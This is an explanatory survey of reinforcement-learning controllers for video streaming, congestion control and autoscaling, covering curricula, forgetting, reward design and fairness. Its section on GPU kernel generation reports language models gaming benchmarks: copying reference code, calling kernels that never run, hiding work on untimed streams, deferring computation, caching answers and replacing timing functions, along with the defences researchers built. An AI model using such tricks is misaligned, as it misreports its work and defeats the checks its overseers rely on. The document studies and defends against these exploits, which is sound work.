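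Xia and colleagues suggest that small training batches are the cause. Each update uses perhaps 20 to 50 randomly chosen environments. If the range is wide, one batch may contain mostly slow links and the next mostly fast ones, so successive updates push the neural network's weights in different directions. A narrow range avoids this but leaves the policy unprepared for conditions outside it. A congestion controller they trained on recorded cellular traces performed worse than BBR on wired traces, and one trained on wired traces performed worse than BBR on cellular traces.

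Their solution, Genet, is a form of curriculum learning, which means choosing the order in which a learner meets its training examples. It looks for conditions where a heuristic still beats the policy in training:

gap(p) = average reward of the heuristic under p − average reward of the policy under p

Here p is a list of five or six settings, such as the bandwidth range and how often the bandwidth changes. The gap is an estimate of regret, measured against a single heuristic.

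Difficulty alone is a poor guide to choosing what to train the policy on. In one video-streaming example, the policy was further from the theoretical optimum on trace set A than on trace set B. Training on A barely improved the policy's performance on A and worsened it on B. Training on B, where the gap between the policy and the heuristic was larger, improved performance on both sets.

Genet begins with ten rounds of ordinary training over the full range. It then searches for the settings with the largest gap, averaging rewards over ten random environments for each candidate. Trying every combination would take too long, so it uses Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new candidate based on earlier results, and stops after 15 steps. Training then draws 30 percent of its environments from the settings it found and 70 percent from the previous mixture. After more training, Genet searches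 again from scratch, because the policy's weak points may have changed. It changes the mixture nine times in all.

Over the widest ranges, Genet's policies earned 8 to 25 percent more reward than conventionally trained ones in video streaming, 14 to 24 percent more in congestion control and 15 percent more in load balancing. These gains were large for 2022, but they were measured in simulation and against older training methods. Xia and colleagues also tested the video and congestion policies on five real network paths, where they beat the baselines in all but two cases. On one path, the bandwidth was so high that no video controller outperformed the others. On another, the queue was deeper than any in training, and Genet's congestion controller did worse than its baselines.

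Genet can therefore make better use of a given training range, but it cannot prepare a policy for conditions outside it. It also rarely trains a policy on conditions that the heuristic handles badly. Cubic, for example, performs badly on links with random loss, so Genet seldom selects those links when it uses Cubic as the heuristic, even if the policy could improve a great deal on them.

### What retraining does to everything else

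Another objection to retraining a policy on its hard cases is that the same weights produce its actions under all conditions. Hè and colleagues argue that an update meant to make a controller send faster on lossy links will also change its behavior on clean ones, and they found that fine-tuning Sage on hard cases reduced its throughput on ordinary traffic. They prefer to leave the weights unchanged and correct the controller's actions from outside.

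The side effects can be severe, as an experiment with Orca showed. Chen and colleagues continued training Orca on a mix of ordinary traces and hard ones generated by their adversarial program. They varied only the share of hard traces, keeping the reward and network design the same.

| Share of hard traces in retraining | Capacity used with random bandwidth changes | Capacity used on a hard trace |
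|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 95.6% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 82.3% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| 80% | 33.7% | 90.4% |
| 100% | 34.2% | 57.2% |

When hard traces made up 20 percent of the training data, Orca gained 6 points on the hard trace and lost about 5 under random changes. Elsewhere in the paper, the figure under random changes for the same mixture is 94.7 percent, a loss of only 1 point. With 80 percent hard traces, Orca did well on the hard trace but used only a third of the capacity under random changes. Training only on hard traces made it worse in both conditions.

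Retraining on the 10 percent mixture was also worse at both than not retraining, which is hard to explain if only the share of hard traces matters. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of the pattern. Chen and colleagues chose 20 percent after comparing these results, so the same share might not work as well for another controller, or even for a second attempt with Orca.

Machine-learning researchers call the extreme form of this problem catastrophic forgetting, and it also occurs outside networking. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three learning algorithms trained on four tasks in sequence, starting with perpendicular parking and then diagonal parking. Two of them lost much of their skill at the first task after training moved to the second. The third, soft actor-critic, kept it for longer because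 it trains on stored past experience, which still included examples of the first task. Its performance declined once too few of those examples remained. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), limiting changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks reduced forgetting but did not prevent it.

These results favour keeping old data in the training set whenever new data arrives. Mowgli, a controller for video calls, can do this because it learns entirely from stored logs. *Mowgli* (Agarwal, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trained the controller with a version of soft actor-critic on logs from Google Congestion Control (GCC), a widely used heuristic for video calls. GCC usually changes the bitrate in the right direction but too late. In one trace, it took 40 seconds to catch up with an increase in bandwidth. Mowgli learns from GCC's logs to make the same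 changes sooner.

The danger in learning from logs is that the algorithm may overestimate the value of an action that the logs never show. Mowgli adds a penalty to the training objective to counter this:

penalty = α × (average estimated return of the policy's actions − average estimated return of the logged actions)

Reducing the penalty during training lowers the estimates for actions unlike those in the logs and raises them for actions that GCC took. Where the logs contain little evidence for an alternative, the policy stays close to GCC. A larger α makes the policy more cautious. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the penalty, the freeze rate at the 90th percentile of calls was 11 times higher.

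This caution did not protect Mowgli from distribution shift. On wired and 3G networks, a policy trained on LTE and 5G logs had a median bitrate 46 percent lower than that of a policy trained on wired and 3G logs, and its freeze rate at the 75th percentile was 40 times higher. The policy trained on wired and 3G logs lost only 1.8 percent of median bitrate on LTE and 5G networks.

Training on both sets of logs nearly solved the problem. On wired and 3G networks, the combined policy had a freeze rate of 1.00 percent at the 75th percentile, compared with 0.77 percent for the specialist, and the specialist's median bitrate was only 4.6 percent higher. Broader training hurt performance much less here than Xia and colleagues found. Learning from a fixed log may help, since every batch can include both kinds of network. The test was also easier in one respect, because it combined two well-represented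 types of network instead of a continuous range of conditions.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained Mowgli on about eight hours of calls over real LTE networks in two American cities, then tested it on the same type of network in two other cities. There, it achieved bitrates 2 to 21 percent higher than GCC's, with no detectable difference in freezes.

For larger shifts, Mowgli's design includes monitoring the logs and retraining when their contents change. The published experiments compare policies trained on fixed datasets, so they do not show how quickly this process would restore performance or how much it would disturb behaviour on familiar networks. Until retraining finishes, callers on the new network must use a policy that was not trained for it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that GCC, whose rules rest on broader assumptions, does not depend on training data in this way.

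## How does a badly chosen reward mislead a controller?

Broad training data and a faithful simulator do not fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. This error is called reward misspecification, and a policy trained under it can score well on the reward while doing the operator's task badly. Reward hacking occurs when the policy gets that score by exploiting the error.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, systematically studied flawed rewards in four simulated tasks: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained policies on nine flawed rewards and scored the results with the true reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable. One flawed reward for traffic control used average speed instead of average journey time. Small neural networks learned to merge a car onto a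 motorway smoothly. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never arrived.

The study shows that a stronger learner can make a bad reward more harmful. But none of its tasks involves controlling a computer system, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in networks and data centres.

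### Wrong weights, wrong stand-ins and missing limits

Most rewards in systems software combine several goals, and the designer must choose a weight for each. Khilji and colleagues found poorly chosen weights in the autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues, which minimises a cost (a reward with its sign reversed). The cost gives missed service targets a weight of 0.90, resources 0.09, and configuration changes 0.01. In the published traces, the learned policy changed the configuration about 1,500 times per test window, compared with 56 times for a simple threshold controller. An operator would care about the extra changes because resizing or restarting a service can disturb requests, but at a weight of 0.01 they hardly affect the total cost.

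When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight to 0.30, the threshold controller's lead under undisturbed conditions grew from 99 to 487 cost units. The weights they tried changed the margin but never which controller won. However, they rescored recorded behaviour rather than retraining the autoscaler, which might have learned to make fewer changes under the higher weight.

A reward can also measure something convenient instead of the real goal. Pensieve's simplest reward counts bitrate, while viewers care about how the picture looks. A studio interview can look sharp at a bitrate that leaves a football match blurred. The reward for raising the bitrate is the same in both cases, so training does not teach the policy to save bandwidth for the scenes that need it.

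SmartOverclock, which controls processor frequency, treats the number of instructions executed per second as a sign of useful work. That usually makes sense, but a program waiting for a shared resource may keep checking for it in a tight loop. A faster clock then lets the program check more often, which raises the instruction count without getting any useful work done.

In Pan's experiments, the true reward fell for three of the four rewards that measured the wrong thing, but for only one of the four that had the right goals with the wrong weights. The experiments covered nine cases, which is too few to establish a rule.

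The remaining error is to treat a limit as one more goal in the sum. A service-level objective (SLO) might require that at most 1 percent of requests take longer than 200 milliseconds. Inside a weighted sum, a policy can miss that target and make up for it by saving on machines. Khilji and colleagues call this a "category error", because an SLO is a condition that the system has to meet, whatever the savings. (A reward can also be right for one user and leave out everyone else, as Aurora's does.)

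### When freezing the video pays

An invented example shows how a wrong weight changes the best policy. It uses Pensieve's simplest reward and varies only μ, the penalty for each second of freezing. The link delivers a steady 2 megabits per second, each chunk lasts four seconds, the buffer is empty, and the player stays at one bitrate.

| Bitrate (invented example) | Download time | Freeze per chunk | Reward with μ = 4.3 | Reward with μ = 0.4 |
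|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | 3.7 s | none | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 2.85 | 5.7 s | 1.7 s | −4.46 | 2.17 |
| 4.3 | 8.6 s | 4.6 s | −15.48 | 2.46 |

With Pensieve's own weight of 4.3 on freezing, the best choice is the bitrate at which the video never freezes. If the weight is lowered to 0.4, the top bitrate becomes the best choice, and the viewer repeatedly gets four seconds of excellent video followed by 4.6 seconds of a frozen picture. An engineer who looked only at the reward would think the controller had improved by a third.

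Once the bitrate exceeds the link's capacity, each additional megabit per second adds 1 to the reward but lengthens each download by the chunk length divided by the capacity, here 4 / 2 = 2 seconds. Permanent freezing therefore increases the reward whenever 2μ is less than 1, or μ is below 0.5. In general, the threshold for μ is the capacity divided by the chunk length. This threshold is below 1.1 for any link too slow to carry the top bitrate, so Pensieve's weight is large enough to prevent this failure.

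Even with that weight, a freeze can score better than a drop in quality. Suppose the last chunk was at 4.3 and the next could be at either 4.3 or 1.85. Dropping to 1.85 loses 2.45 points for quality and another 2.45 for the jump. The total of 4.9 equals the penalty for about 1.1 seconds of freezing. On that chunk alone, staying at 4.3 scores better if the freeze it causes is shorter than that.

The right penalty for freezing depends on what viewers prefer, and designers have set it very differently. One second of freezing cancels out the quality of one top-bitrate video chunk in Pensieve's reward, but about six typical chunks in the score that Fugu's planner uses.

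### How Facebook searched for its weights

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided choosing the weights by hand. They built ABRL, a learned bitrate controller for Facebook's web video platform, which already had a well-tuned heuristic. The aim was to beat that heuristic on every measure at once, with higher bitrates, less time stalled and fewer stalls. No particular set of weights follows from such an aim. The reward for each chunk had five adjustable numbers:

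reward = w₁ × b^v₁ − w₂ × d^v₂ + w₃ × [1 if d > 0, otherwise 0]

Here b is the bitrate and d is the time stalled. An exponent v₁ below 1 makes each further increase in bitrate worth less than the one before. An exponent v₂ above 1 penalizes one long stall more than several short ones with the same total length. The last term counts stalls regardless of their length. The formula adds this term, so w₃ must be negative to act as a penalty.

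The team treated the whole of reinforcement learning as a box with five dials. They set the dials, trained a policy until it stopped improving, and tested it in the simulator on traces it had not trained on. The test gave two results, the average video quality q and the stall rate l. The search was for the settings w that solve

maximise q(w), subject to l(w) / lₛ ≤ C

where lₛ is the stall rate of the heuristic already in production. The operator now has to choose only C, which has a plain meaning. In the reported search, stalling could be at most 5 percent worse than the heuristic's, so C was 1.05.

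Testing each setting of the weights requires a full training run, so the team used Bayesian optimisation, which Genet also uses to find hard conditions. They began with 64 random settings and fitted a statistical model that predicts q and l for untried settings, with the uncertainty of each prediction. They then tried the settings with the highest expected improvement in quality, weighted by the probability of meeting the stall limit. In an invented example, a setting with an expected improvement of 2 percent and a 30 percent chance of meeting the limit scores 0.6. A setting with an expected improvement of 1 percent and a 90 percent chance scores 0.9, so the search would try it first. Two training runs with the same weights give different policies because training involves chance, so the team trained several times per setting and gave the statistical model the spread of the results.

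After three rounds, the search had found the settings with the best compromises between quality and stalling. A few beat the heuristic on both. Far more settings improved quality than reduced stalls, which suggests that a designer guessing at weights would probably have chosen a controller that stalls more. For the live trial, the team picked policies from the region where stalling fell most.

The method solves only the problem of choosing weights. ABRL measures quality as bitrate, so, like Pensieve, it gives a sharper interview as much credit as a sharper football match. The stall rates also came from a simulator that replays recorded throughput, which introduces bias.

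### Limits instead of penalties

Mao and colleagues applied the limit during the search but still used a weighted sum in training. Khilji and colleagues want to make an operator's commitments part of the learning problem, as constraints that a policy must satisfy while it optimises everything else.

The reason to do so is that no fixed penalty has the same effect as a limit under all conditions. In another invented example, an autoscaler can run 8, 10 or 12 machines, and the SLO allows up to 1 percent of requests to be slow.

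| Machines (invented example) | Slow requests on an ordinary day | Slow requests on a busy day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The operator wants 10 machines on the ordinary day and 12 on the busy one. Suppose the autoscaler minimises the number of machines plus w times the percentage of slow requests. On the ordinary day, 10 machines minimise this sum only if w is between 2.5 and 5. With a lower weight the autoscaler runs 8 machines and misses the target, and with a higher one it runs two unneeded machines. On the busy day, 12 machines minimise the sum only if w is above 6.7. No weight therefore gives the right number on both days, but the instruction "use the fewest machines that keep slow requests under 1 percent" does.

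A common way to train with a constraint is to raise the penalty's weight while the policy breaks the limit and lower it while the policy stays within the limit. The policy still learns from a weighted sum, with the weight determined by the limit.

Constraints also have drawbacks. They can take a lot of computing time. ABRL's search needed at least 64 complete trainings, plus the repeats, before it could start choosing settings intelligently. A limit may also be impossible to meet. If demand exceeds what all the machines can serve, every option breaks the SLO, and a constraint alone gives no reason to prefer 2 percent of requests being slow to 20 percent. The designer then needs a second rule, which will probably be a penalty again.

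The limit also has to apply to the right quantity. Before deployment, Facebook's team replaced ABRL's neural network with a simple linear formula that engineers could inspect. In simulation, this raised the average stall rate by 0.8 percent but the 95th percentile by 8.9 percent. A 5 percent limit on the increase would have ruled out the change only if it applied to the 95th percentile. Similarly, if an SLO covers a whole month, a constraint that applies to every minute is stricter than the SLO requires and wastes machines.

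Khilji and colleagues argue for constraints without testing any, so their paper is not evidence that constrained controllers do better in production. They also propose that results list SLO violations, configuration changes, overload and the slowest response times separately, so that readers can apply their own weights. This would take less work than adding constraints, and operators could do it now.

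### Reward hacking in generated GPU code

A controller that picks one of six bitrates can exploit a bad reward, but it cannot tamper with the clock that measures stalls. Programs that write other programs have more freedom, and the best-documented cases of reward hacking in systems software involve them. Since 2025, several teams have used reinforcement learning to train language models to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on a graphics processor (GPU). The model's action is a complete piece of code, and the reward depends on how fast that code runs, which seems like an objective measure.

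Most of this work uses KernelBench, a collection of 250 tasks. Each task supplies a working reference program written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and asks for a faster equivalent. An evaluator runs both programs on random inputs, checks that the outputs agree within a tolerance, and times them. The basic score is

speedup = running time of the reference / running time of the new code

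with zero for code that fails or gives wrong answers. The generated code often runs in the same process as the evaluator, and there it can interfere with the test.

#### Copying the reference

The easiest way for a model to give a correct answer is to copy the reference program. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gave each correct kernel 0.3 points plus its speedup, so a copy, with a speedup of 1, earned 1.3. In early experiments with a small model, many answers called the PyTorch code directly or inherited it from the reference program. Others contained a broken kernel and code that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed.

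The training method made this worse. It sampled 16 answers per task and scored each by how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the group's average. If 15 honest attempts fail and one copy earns 1.3, the copy is 3.9 standard deviations above average, and training pushes the model strongly towards copying. If half the answers are correct and earn 1.3, each is only one standard deviation above average, and a copy has no advantage over an equally fast kernel from an honest attempt.

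Baronio and colleagues therefore switched to a more capable model that could solve some tasks legitimately from the start. This reduced the problem, but on tasks that combine several operations, the stronger model still rewrote the trivial ones and left the most computationally demanding one in PyTorch. The team then gave zero reward to any answer containing PyTorch's own operators, or the programming keywords that had made the fallback and the inheritance possible. Such rules are crude, since legitimate code can use those keywords too, but they are easy to apply and require no judgement.

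The same behaviour appeared with a much stronger model. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5 at the company Makora and listed six kinds of hack. All of them avoid doing the real work in a new kernel:

- calling the standard operator and writing no kernel
- calling the standard operator, then passing the result through a kernel that merely copies it
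- adding zeros or multiplying by ones in a kernel
- running a kernel and ignoring its output
- putting the kernel in a branch of the program that never runs
- defining a kernel and never calling it

Tehrani and colleagues trace which parts of the program the evaluator can reach from its starting point and give zero reward if no kernel is among them, because a ban on certain words would miss most of these hacks. The trace catches a kernel that nothing calls but misses one that only adds zeros, so a second copy of GPT-5 also checks the code against a list of known hacks and can report unfamiliar ones. This judge can still miss a hack or flag a legitimate kernel.

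#### Misleading the timer

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a more serious fault in the evaluator. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. KernelBench put a start marker and an end marker in the main stream and measured the time between them. Some generated programs opened another stream and did the calculation there, so the GPU reached the end marker almost immediately, while the calculation was still running.

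Of the 250 programs that training produced, 82 (32.8 percent) did this. They made the whole collection appear 18 times faster, although the calculations were no faster. Instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent it. Li and colleagues changed the evaluator to wait for every stream to finish before it stops the timer.

Another trick delayed the calculation until after the timing ended. The program returned a placeholder that looked like an answer and did the arithmetic only when the correctness check read it. Users on GitHub spotted the trick. The repaired evaluator requires the output to be an ordinary block of numbers on the right device, with memory already allocated.

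With the repaired evaluator, the average speedup is 3.12 times and the median is 1.42 times. The faulty timer had given a speedup of 18 times.

#### Caching answers and shrinking the task

Some of CUDA-L1's programs saved each answer under the memory address of its input and returned the old answer when a later input occupied the same address. The old answer occasionally passed the correctness check, even though the new input contained different numbers, because the check accepted any output within a tolerance of the right value. Other programs reduced the size of the problem, for example by processing fewer items at once. The prompt now forbids both practices.

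Kevin's team found a related bug that needed no saved answers. KernelBench ran the reference first, and the new kernel then received the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the result could pass. The team fixed this by running the new kernel first.

#### Making a successful hack worth less

Each of these repairs closes one loophole, and the designers learned of it only after training had found it. Li and colleagues added two broader defences. When the reward jumps, another language model inspects the code, with the three most similar cases from a growing database of known hacks for comparison. They also limit how much any single result can count:

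limited reward = (r − mean) / standard deviation, cut off at −1.5 and +1.5

If the mean speedup is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, a false speedup of 18 is 42 standard deviations above the mean. After the cut-off, it counts the same as a speedup of 1.8. The hack is still rewarded, but it no longer dominates the training. However, any real speedup above 1.8 also counts as only 1.8.

The reward for GPT-5 flattens out in a similar way. It runs from 0 to 1, and a correct kernel that only matches the speed of the PyTorch compiler's gets about 0.55, so even an infinite speedup could add only another 0.45. After training, the share of correct kernels rose from 43.7 to 77.0 percent, but their typical speed relative to the compiler's kernels rose only from 0.73 to 0.81, which is still slower. Tehrani and colleagues attribute this partly to the mild reward for speed and partly to the trained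 model also solving harder tasks, where large speedups are rare.

The balance between correctness and speed also depends on the reward weights. When Baronio and colleagues raised the reward for correctness from 0.3 to 1, the model concentrated on safe, slow kernels. With no reward for correctness, training stalled. When they rewarded code merely for compiling, the model produced code that compiled but did not work.

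### The same exploits without training

Reward hacking can occur without reinforcement learning on the task at hand. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) built *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark of 235 GPU tasks, at NVIDIA and ran a team of AI agents on it to produce strong reference solutions. The agents wrote code, submitted it, read the score and tried again, and each new group could start from the best earlier solutions. Nobody was training the agents, and the exploits came from their repeated attempts to raise a score at test time.

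The evaluator flagged and rejected 589 submissions, 14.5 percent of the total.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task specifies | 259 | 6.4% | Tighter tolerances |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% | Checking that these functions are unchanged before and after each run |
| Running work on a stream that the timer does not cover | 100 | 2.5% | Banning additional streams |
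| Returning saved answers | 67 | 1.6% | Moving the inputs to new memory addresses for every run |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% | Counting threads, repeating the correctness test with new inputs, review by a language model |

The largest group, submissions that lower precision, is also the most debatable, because lowering precision is a normal way to speed up a calculation and Lin and colleagues allow it where the result stays within tight tolerances. Without that group, 8.1 percent of submissions are flagged. The true rate of hacking could be higher than either figure, since the count includes only what the evaluator caught.

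Lin and colleagues also have a check that works without knowing the exploit. For each task, they calculate the shortest time the hardware could take from the number of operations, the amount of data to move, and the GPU's peak speeds. A kernel that appears to beat this limit triggers a review, because either the limit or the measurement must be wrong. A hack whose apparent speedup stays within the limit would pass this check.

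These defences also restrict honest programmers. The ban on additional streams rules out a legitimate way of running work in parallel, so some submissions cannot match the reference solutions, which may use extra streams. Lin and colleagues accept this because large kernels gain little from several streams. New exploits still turn up, so a person reviews every solution before it becomes a new reference.

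### Whether the repairs have held

Later evidence on known exploits is encouraging. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, report that automated repairs cut the success rate of published exploits on KernelBench from 62 percent to zero. The repairs also cut the success rates of two stronger models that looked for their own exploits, from 76 and 61 percent to zero. However, one repair also blocked a legitimate way of loading code.

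A result of zero against particular attackers does not rule out exploits that nobody has tried. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for a different family of AI chips, still describes kernel benchmarks as vulnerable. It includes rules against hacking in the benchmark's definition, whereas earlier projects added them after an incident. For example, a kernel earns credit only if the evaluator can check its output and attribute the measured time to that kernel.

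*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) attributes the problem to using an isolated kernel's speed as a stand-in for the speed of the complete software that uses it. The two usually rise together, but not always. The benchmark therefore tests each kernel under conditions close to those of a full AI framework, where a kernel gains much less by hiding or postponing its work.

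## What happens when several controllers share a network?

Aurora's reward counts only the sender's own traffic, which is reasonable for a sender that has a link to itself. Liao and colleagues give it as

reward = 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

Suppose one Aurora flow has 72 of a link's 80 megabits per second and a second flow has the other 8. If 32 megabits per second moved from the first flow to the second, each would have 40. The link would be as full as before, so delay and loss would stay roughly the same. The first flow's reward would fall with its throughput, since that reward does not include the second flow's gain.

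A sender trained alone also gets a misleading picture of congestion. During training, it causes every queue itself and can drain the queue by slowing down, but on a shared link another flow may take the capacity as soon as the sender frees it, so slowing down may bring no benefit.

### How ordinary flows reach equal shares

Traditional TCP senders do not count each other's throughput either, but their rule for changing speed brings their rates closer together. Each sender adds a fixed amount to its rate every round trip and cuts the rate by a fraction, typically half, when it loses a packet. Engineers call this rule additive increase and multiplicative decrease.

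Suppose two flows fill a 100-megabit link at rates of 80 and 20. Both lose packets and halve their rates, to 40 and 10. Each then adds 25 before the link is full again, at 65 and 35. Each cut halves the gap between the flows and the equal additions leave it unchanged, so it shrinks from 60 to 30, then to 15 and 7.5. The rates even out best when both flows have the same base delay, because a flow with shorter round trips adds to its rate more often. Cubic speeds up along a different curve but also cuts its rate by a fixed fraction.

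The usual measure of how evenly n flows share a link is Jain's fairness index:

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the flows' throughputs. For two flows with shares of 9 and 1, J is 10² / (2 × (81 + 1)) = 100/164, or about 0.61. Equal shares give 1. The minimum is 1/n, when one flow has everything, which is 0.5 for two flows. Moderate inequality lowers the index only slightly, so J is still 0.9 when one of two flows has twice the other's share.

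### How learned controllers share a link

To test fairness in their emulation study, Mazilu and colleagues started one flow on a 100-megabit-per-second link and later added a second that used the same controller. They compared the two flows' throughputs over the last 500 round trips, at base delays from 20 to 200 milliseconds. They also varied the buffer size, measured in bandwidth-delay products. One bandwidth-delay product is the amount of data that fills the path, such as 1 megabyte at 100 megabits per second and 80 milliseconds.

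When two Orca flows shared a link with a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product, one consistently took more than twice the other's share. Cubic divided the link much more evenly, although Orca itself contains Cubic. Liao and colleagues suggest that Orca's learned part overrides some of the reactions to loss that make Cubic fair.

Astraea, whose reward includes fairness, shared the link almost equally at delays within its training range of 10 to 140 milliseconds. From 160 to 200 milliseconds, the shares became less equal. When only one of the two flows had a delay that long, they still shared the link well. Sharing was worst with four Astraea flows that all had a delay of 200 milliseconds. They quickly settled at stable rates, but the flow that started first kept far more than its fair share.

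Heuristic controllers can also share bandwidth unfairly. Cubic and BBR both shared it less evenly with a buffer of four bandwidth-delay products than with smaller buffers. Losses are rarer with a large buffer, so Cubic flows make fewer of the window cuts that even out their shares.

A new controller on the internet would also have to share links with Cubic, and the learned controllers took either too much bandwidth or too little. Orca took almost the whole link from Cubic when the buffer held a fifth of a bandwidth-delay product. With a buffer of four bandwidth-delay products, Astraea got almost none of the link at longer delays, because Cubic filled the buffer and Astraea's training penalises delay.

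The order in which flows started also mattered. In a test with a base delay of 100 milliseconds and a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product, Orca and Cubic got similar shares when Cubic started first, but Orca dominated when it had the head start. Mazilu and colleagues attribute this to Orca's reliance on the lowest delay and highest bandwidth it has measured. A flow that joins a busy link never measures the empty path, so it behaves less aggressively.

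### Training several senders together

Astraea's designers, Liao and colleagues, put two to five flows on the same simulated bottleneck, with random starting times and different delays. All of them use one policy and receive one reward:

reward = 0.1 × utilisation − 0.02 × delay − 1 × loss − 0.02 × unfairness − 0.01 × instability

Utilisation is the flows' combined throughput divided by the link's capacity. Unfairness is the standard deviation of the flows' recent average throughputs, divided by their total. A flow that takes bandwidth from another therefore increases the unfairness penalty without raising utilisation.

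Jain's index would have been a weak training signal because it barely changes when flows are close to equal. If two flows split 100 megabits per second 60 to 40, the index falls only 0.04 from its maximum, while Astraea's unfairness term rises from 0 to 0.1. (Liao and colleagues state 0.19 for this split, which does not match their formula.) At 55 to 45, the index is only 0.01 below its maximum, while the unfairness term is still 0.05. The policy therefore still gets a noticeable reward for removing the small differences that remain.

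Training uses a second neural network, the critic, which estimates the return that follows an action. The critic receives information that no real sender has, including the link's capacity, the number of flows, and the throughputs of the fastest and slowest flows. This makes it easier to tell whether a change in reward came from one flow's action or those of other flows. The policy receives only its own flow's measurements, and a deployed sender runs only the policy.

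Astraea's trained policy tolerates more delay when its flow has little bandwidth. Flows at the same bottleneck share a queue, so at a given delay a large flow slows down and a small one speeds up until they have equal bandwidth. This may explain why Astraea also shared bandwidth well in its designers' tests with 50 flows, ten times as many as in training.

In those tests, Astraea's average Jain index was 0.991 for flows that joined and left a 100-megabit link. That figure may overstate the policy's fairness, because Mazilu and colleagues found that the published configuration turned on fair queueing, in which the network gives each flow its own queue and serves the queues in turn. This makes it hard for even an aggressive sender to take more than its share. They could not confirm that the original experiments used this setting, but in their own tests without it, they found Astraea "very good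 but not exceptional".

### A reward with a fair equilibrium

Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, took a different approach at NVIDIA. Their reward uses only what a single sender can measure, yet all the senders on a congested link can maximise it together only by sharing equally:

reward = −(target − (RTT / base RTT) × √rate)²

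The fraction is the RTT inflation, the current round-trip time divided by the base delay. The target is a constant that every sender uses.

A sender gets the highest possible reward, 0, when its inflation multiplied by √rate equals the target. In a busy data centre, waiting in the queue takes far longer than crossing the empty network, so Tessler and colleagues assume that all flows through a congested point have about the same inflation. If all senders have the same target and inflation, they can all get the highest reward only when their rates are equal.

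Suppose two flows have 0.8 and 0.2 of a link, the inflation is 1.41 and the target is 1. For the large flow, inflation times the square root of its share is 1.41 × √0.8 = 1.26. This is above the target, so the flow gets more reward by slowing down. For the small flow, the product is 1.41 × √0.2 = 0.63, which is below the target, so it gets more reward by speeding up. At 0.5 each, both products are 1 and neither flow can get more reward by changing its rate.

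The square root lets one target work for any number of flows. An earlier result on router buffers suggests that when N flows each send at their fair rate of 1/N, inflation is roughly √N. Multiplying inflation by the square root of the rate then gives roughly √N × √(1/N) = 1 for any N.

The argument depends on the flows having equal RTT inflation. If a queue adds 40 microseconds to one path with a base RTT of 10 microseconds and another with a base RTT of 40, their RTTs grow by factors of 5 and 2. To reach the same target, the second flow would have to send 6.25 times as fast as the first.

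Training can also fail to find a fair optimum. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed to learn from this same reward. When several senders learn at once, the conditions for each keep changing, and PPO adds to the changes by choosing actions partly at random. Tessler and colleagues instead trained a policy whose actions involve no randomness, and used the reward formula to calculate whether each rate should go up or down.

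They trained their controller on two, four and eight flows sending to one receiver, then simulated much larger groups. The table compares the controller with two heuristics used in data centres, giving the slowest flow's rate as a percentage of the fastest flow's.

| Number of flows | NVIDIA's learned controller | DCQCN | Swift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 95% | 56% | 94% |
| 1,024 | 70% | 50% | 96% |
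| 4,096 | 44% | 65% | 85% |
| 8,192 | 29% | 64% | Failed, with long periods of packet loss |

The learned controller kept the link at least 90 percent busy throughout and avoided the extended packet loss that made Swift fail. But it shared the link steadily less fairly as the number of flows moved away from the training range, and at 4,096 flows both heuristics were fairer. For their tests on real network cards, Tessler and colleagues reported only how much of the link's capacity the controller used.

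### When a stronger fairness penalty backfires

Adding a fairness penalty to an existing controller is simpler than redesigning its training, but it can go wrong. *Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026), a student project, penalised Aurora for any throughput above its estimated fair share. Mbrice and Liu trained one policy for each penalty weight and tested each one against an unmodified Aurora flow in a simple simulator.

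| Weight on the penalty | Jain's index | Penalised flow (Mbps) | Unmodified flow (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.854 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

At a weight of 5, the flow with the strongest incentive to hold back took nearly eight times as much bandwidth as its competitor. Mbrice and Liu suspect this happened because the penalised flow had the link to itself for the first 50 steps of each test, and the policy may have learned to speed up sharply then and hold its position. They trained only once per weight, so an unlucky training run could also explain the result. Astraea's fairness was much less sensitive to its weight. Jain's index stayed high as Liao and colleagues raised the weight from 0.05 to 0.35.

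None of the penalties did better than unmodified Aurora. Two unmodified flows scored 0.901, so the project did not reproduce the severe unfairness between Aurora flows that Liao and colleagues had reported. Mbrice and Liu suggest that random packet loss in training made their version of Aurora quick to back off. Their simulator is also much simpler than the emulated link in the earlier test.

Against Cubic, however, their unmodified Aurora got 9.5 times Cubic's throughput. The penalty with a weight of 2 raised the ratio to 13, while quadrupling Aurora's original penalty for packet loss reduced it to 5.2. A penalty that makes sharing tolerable with one kind of competitor may therefore make it worse with another.

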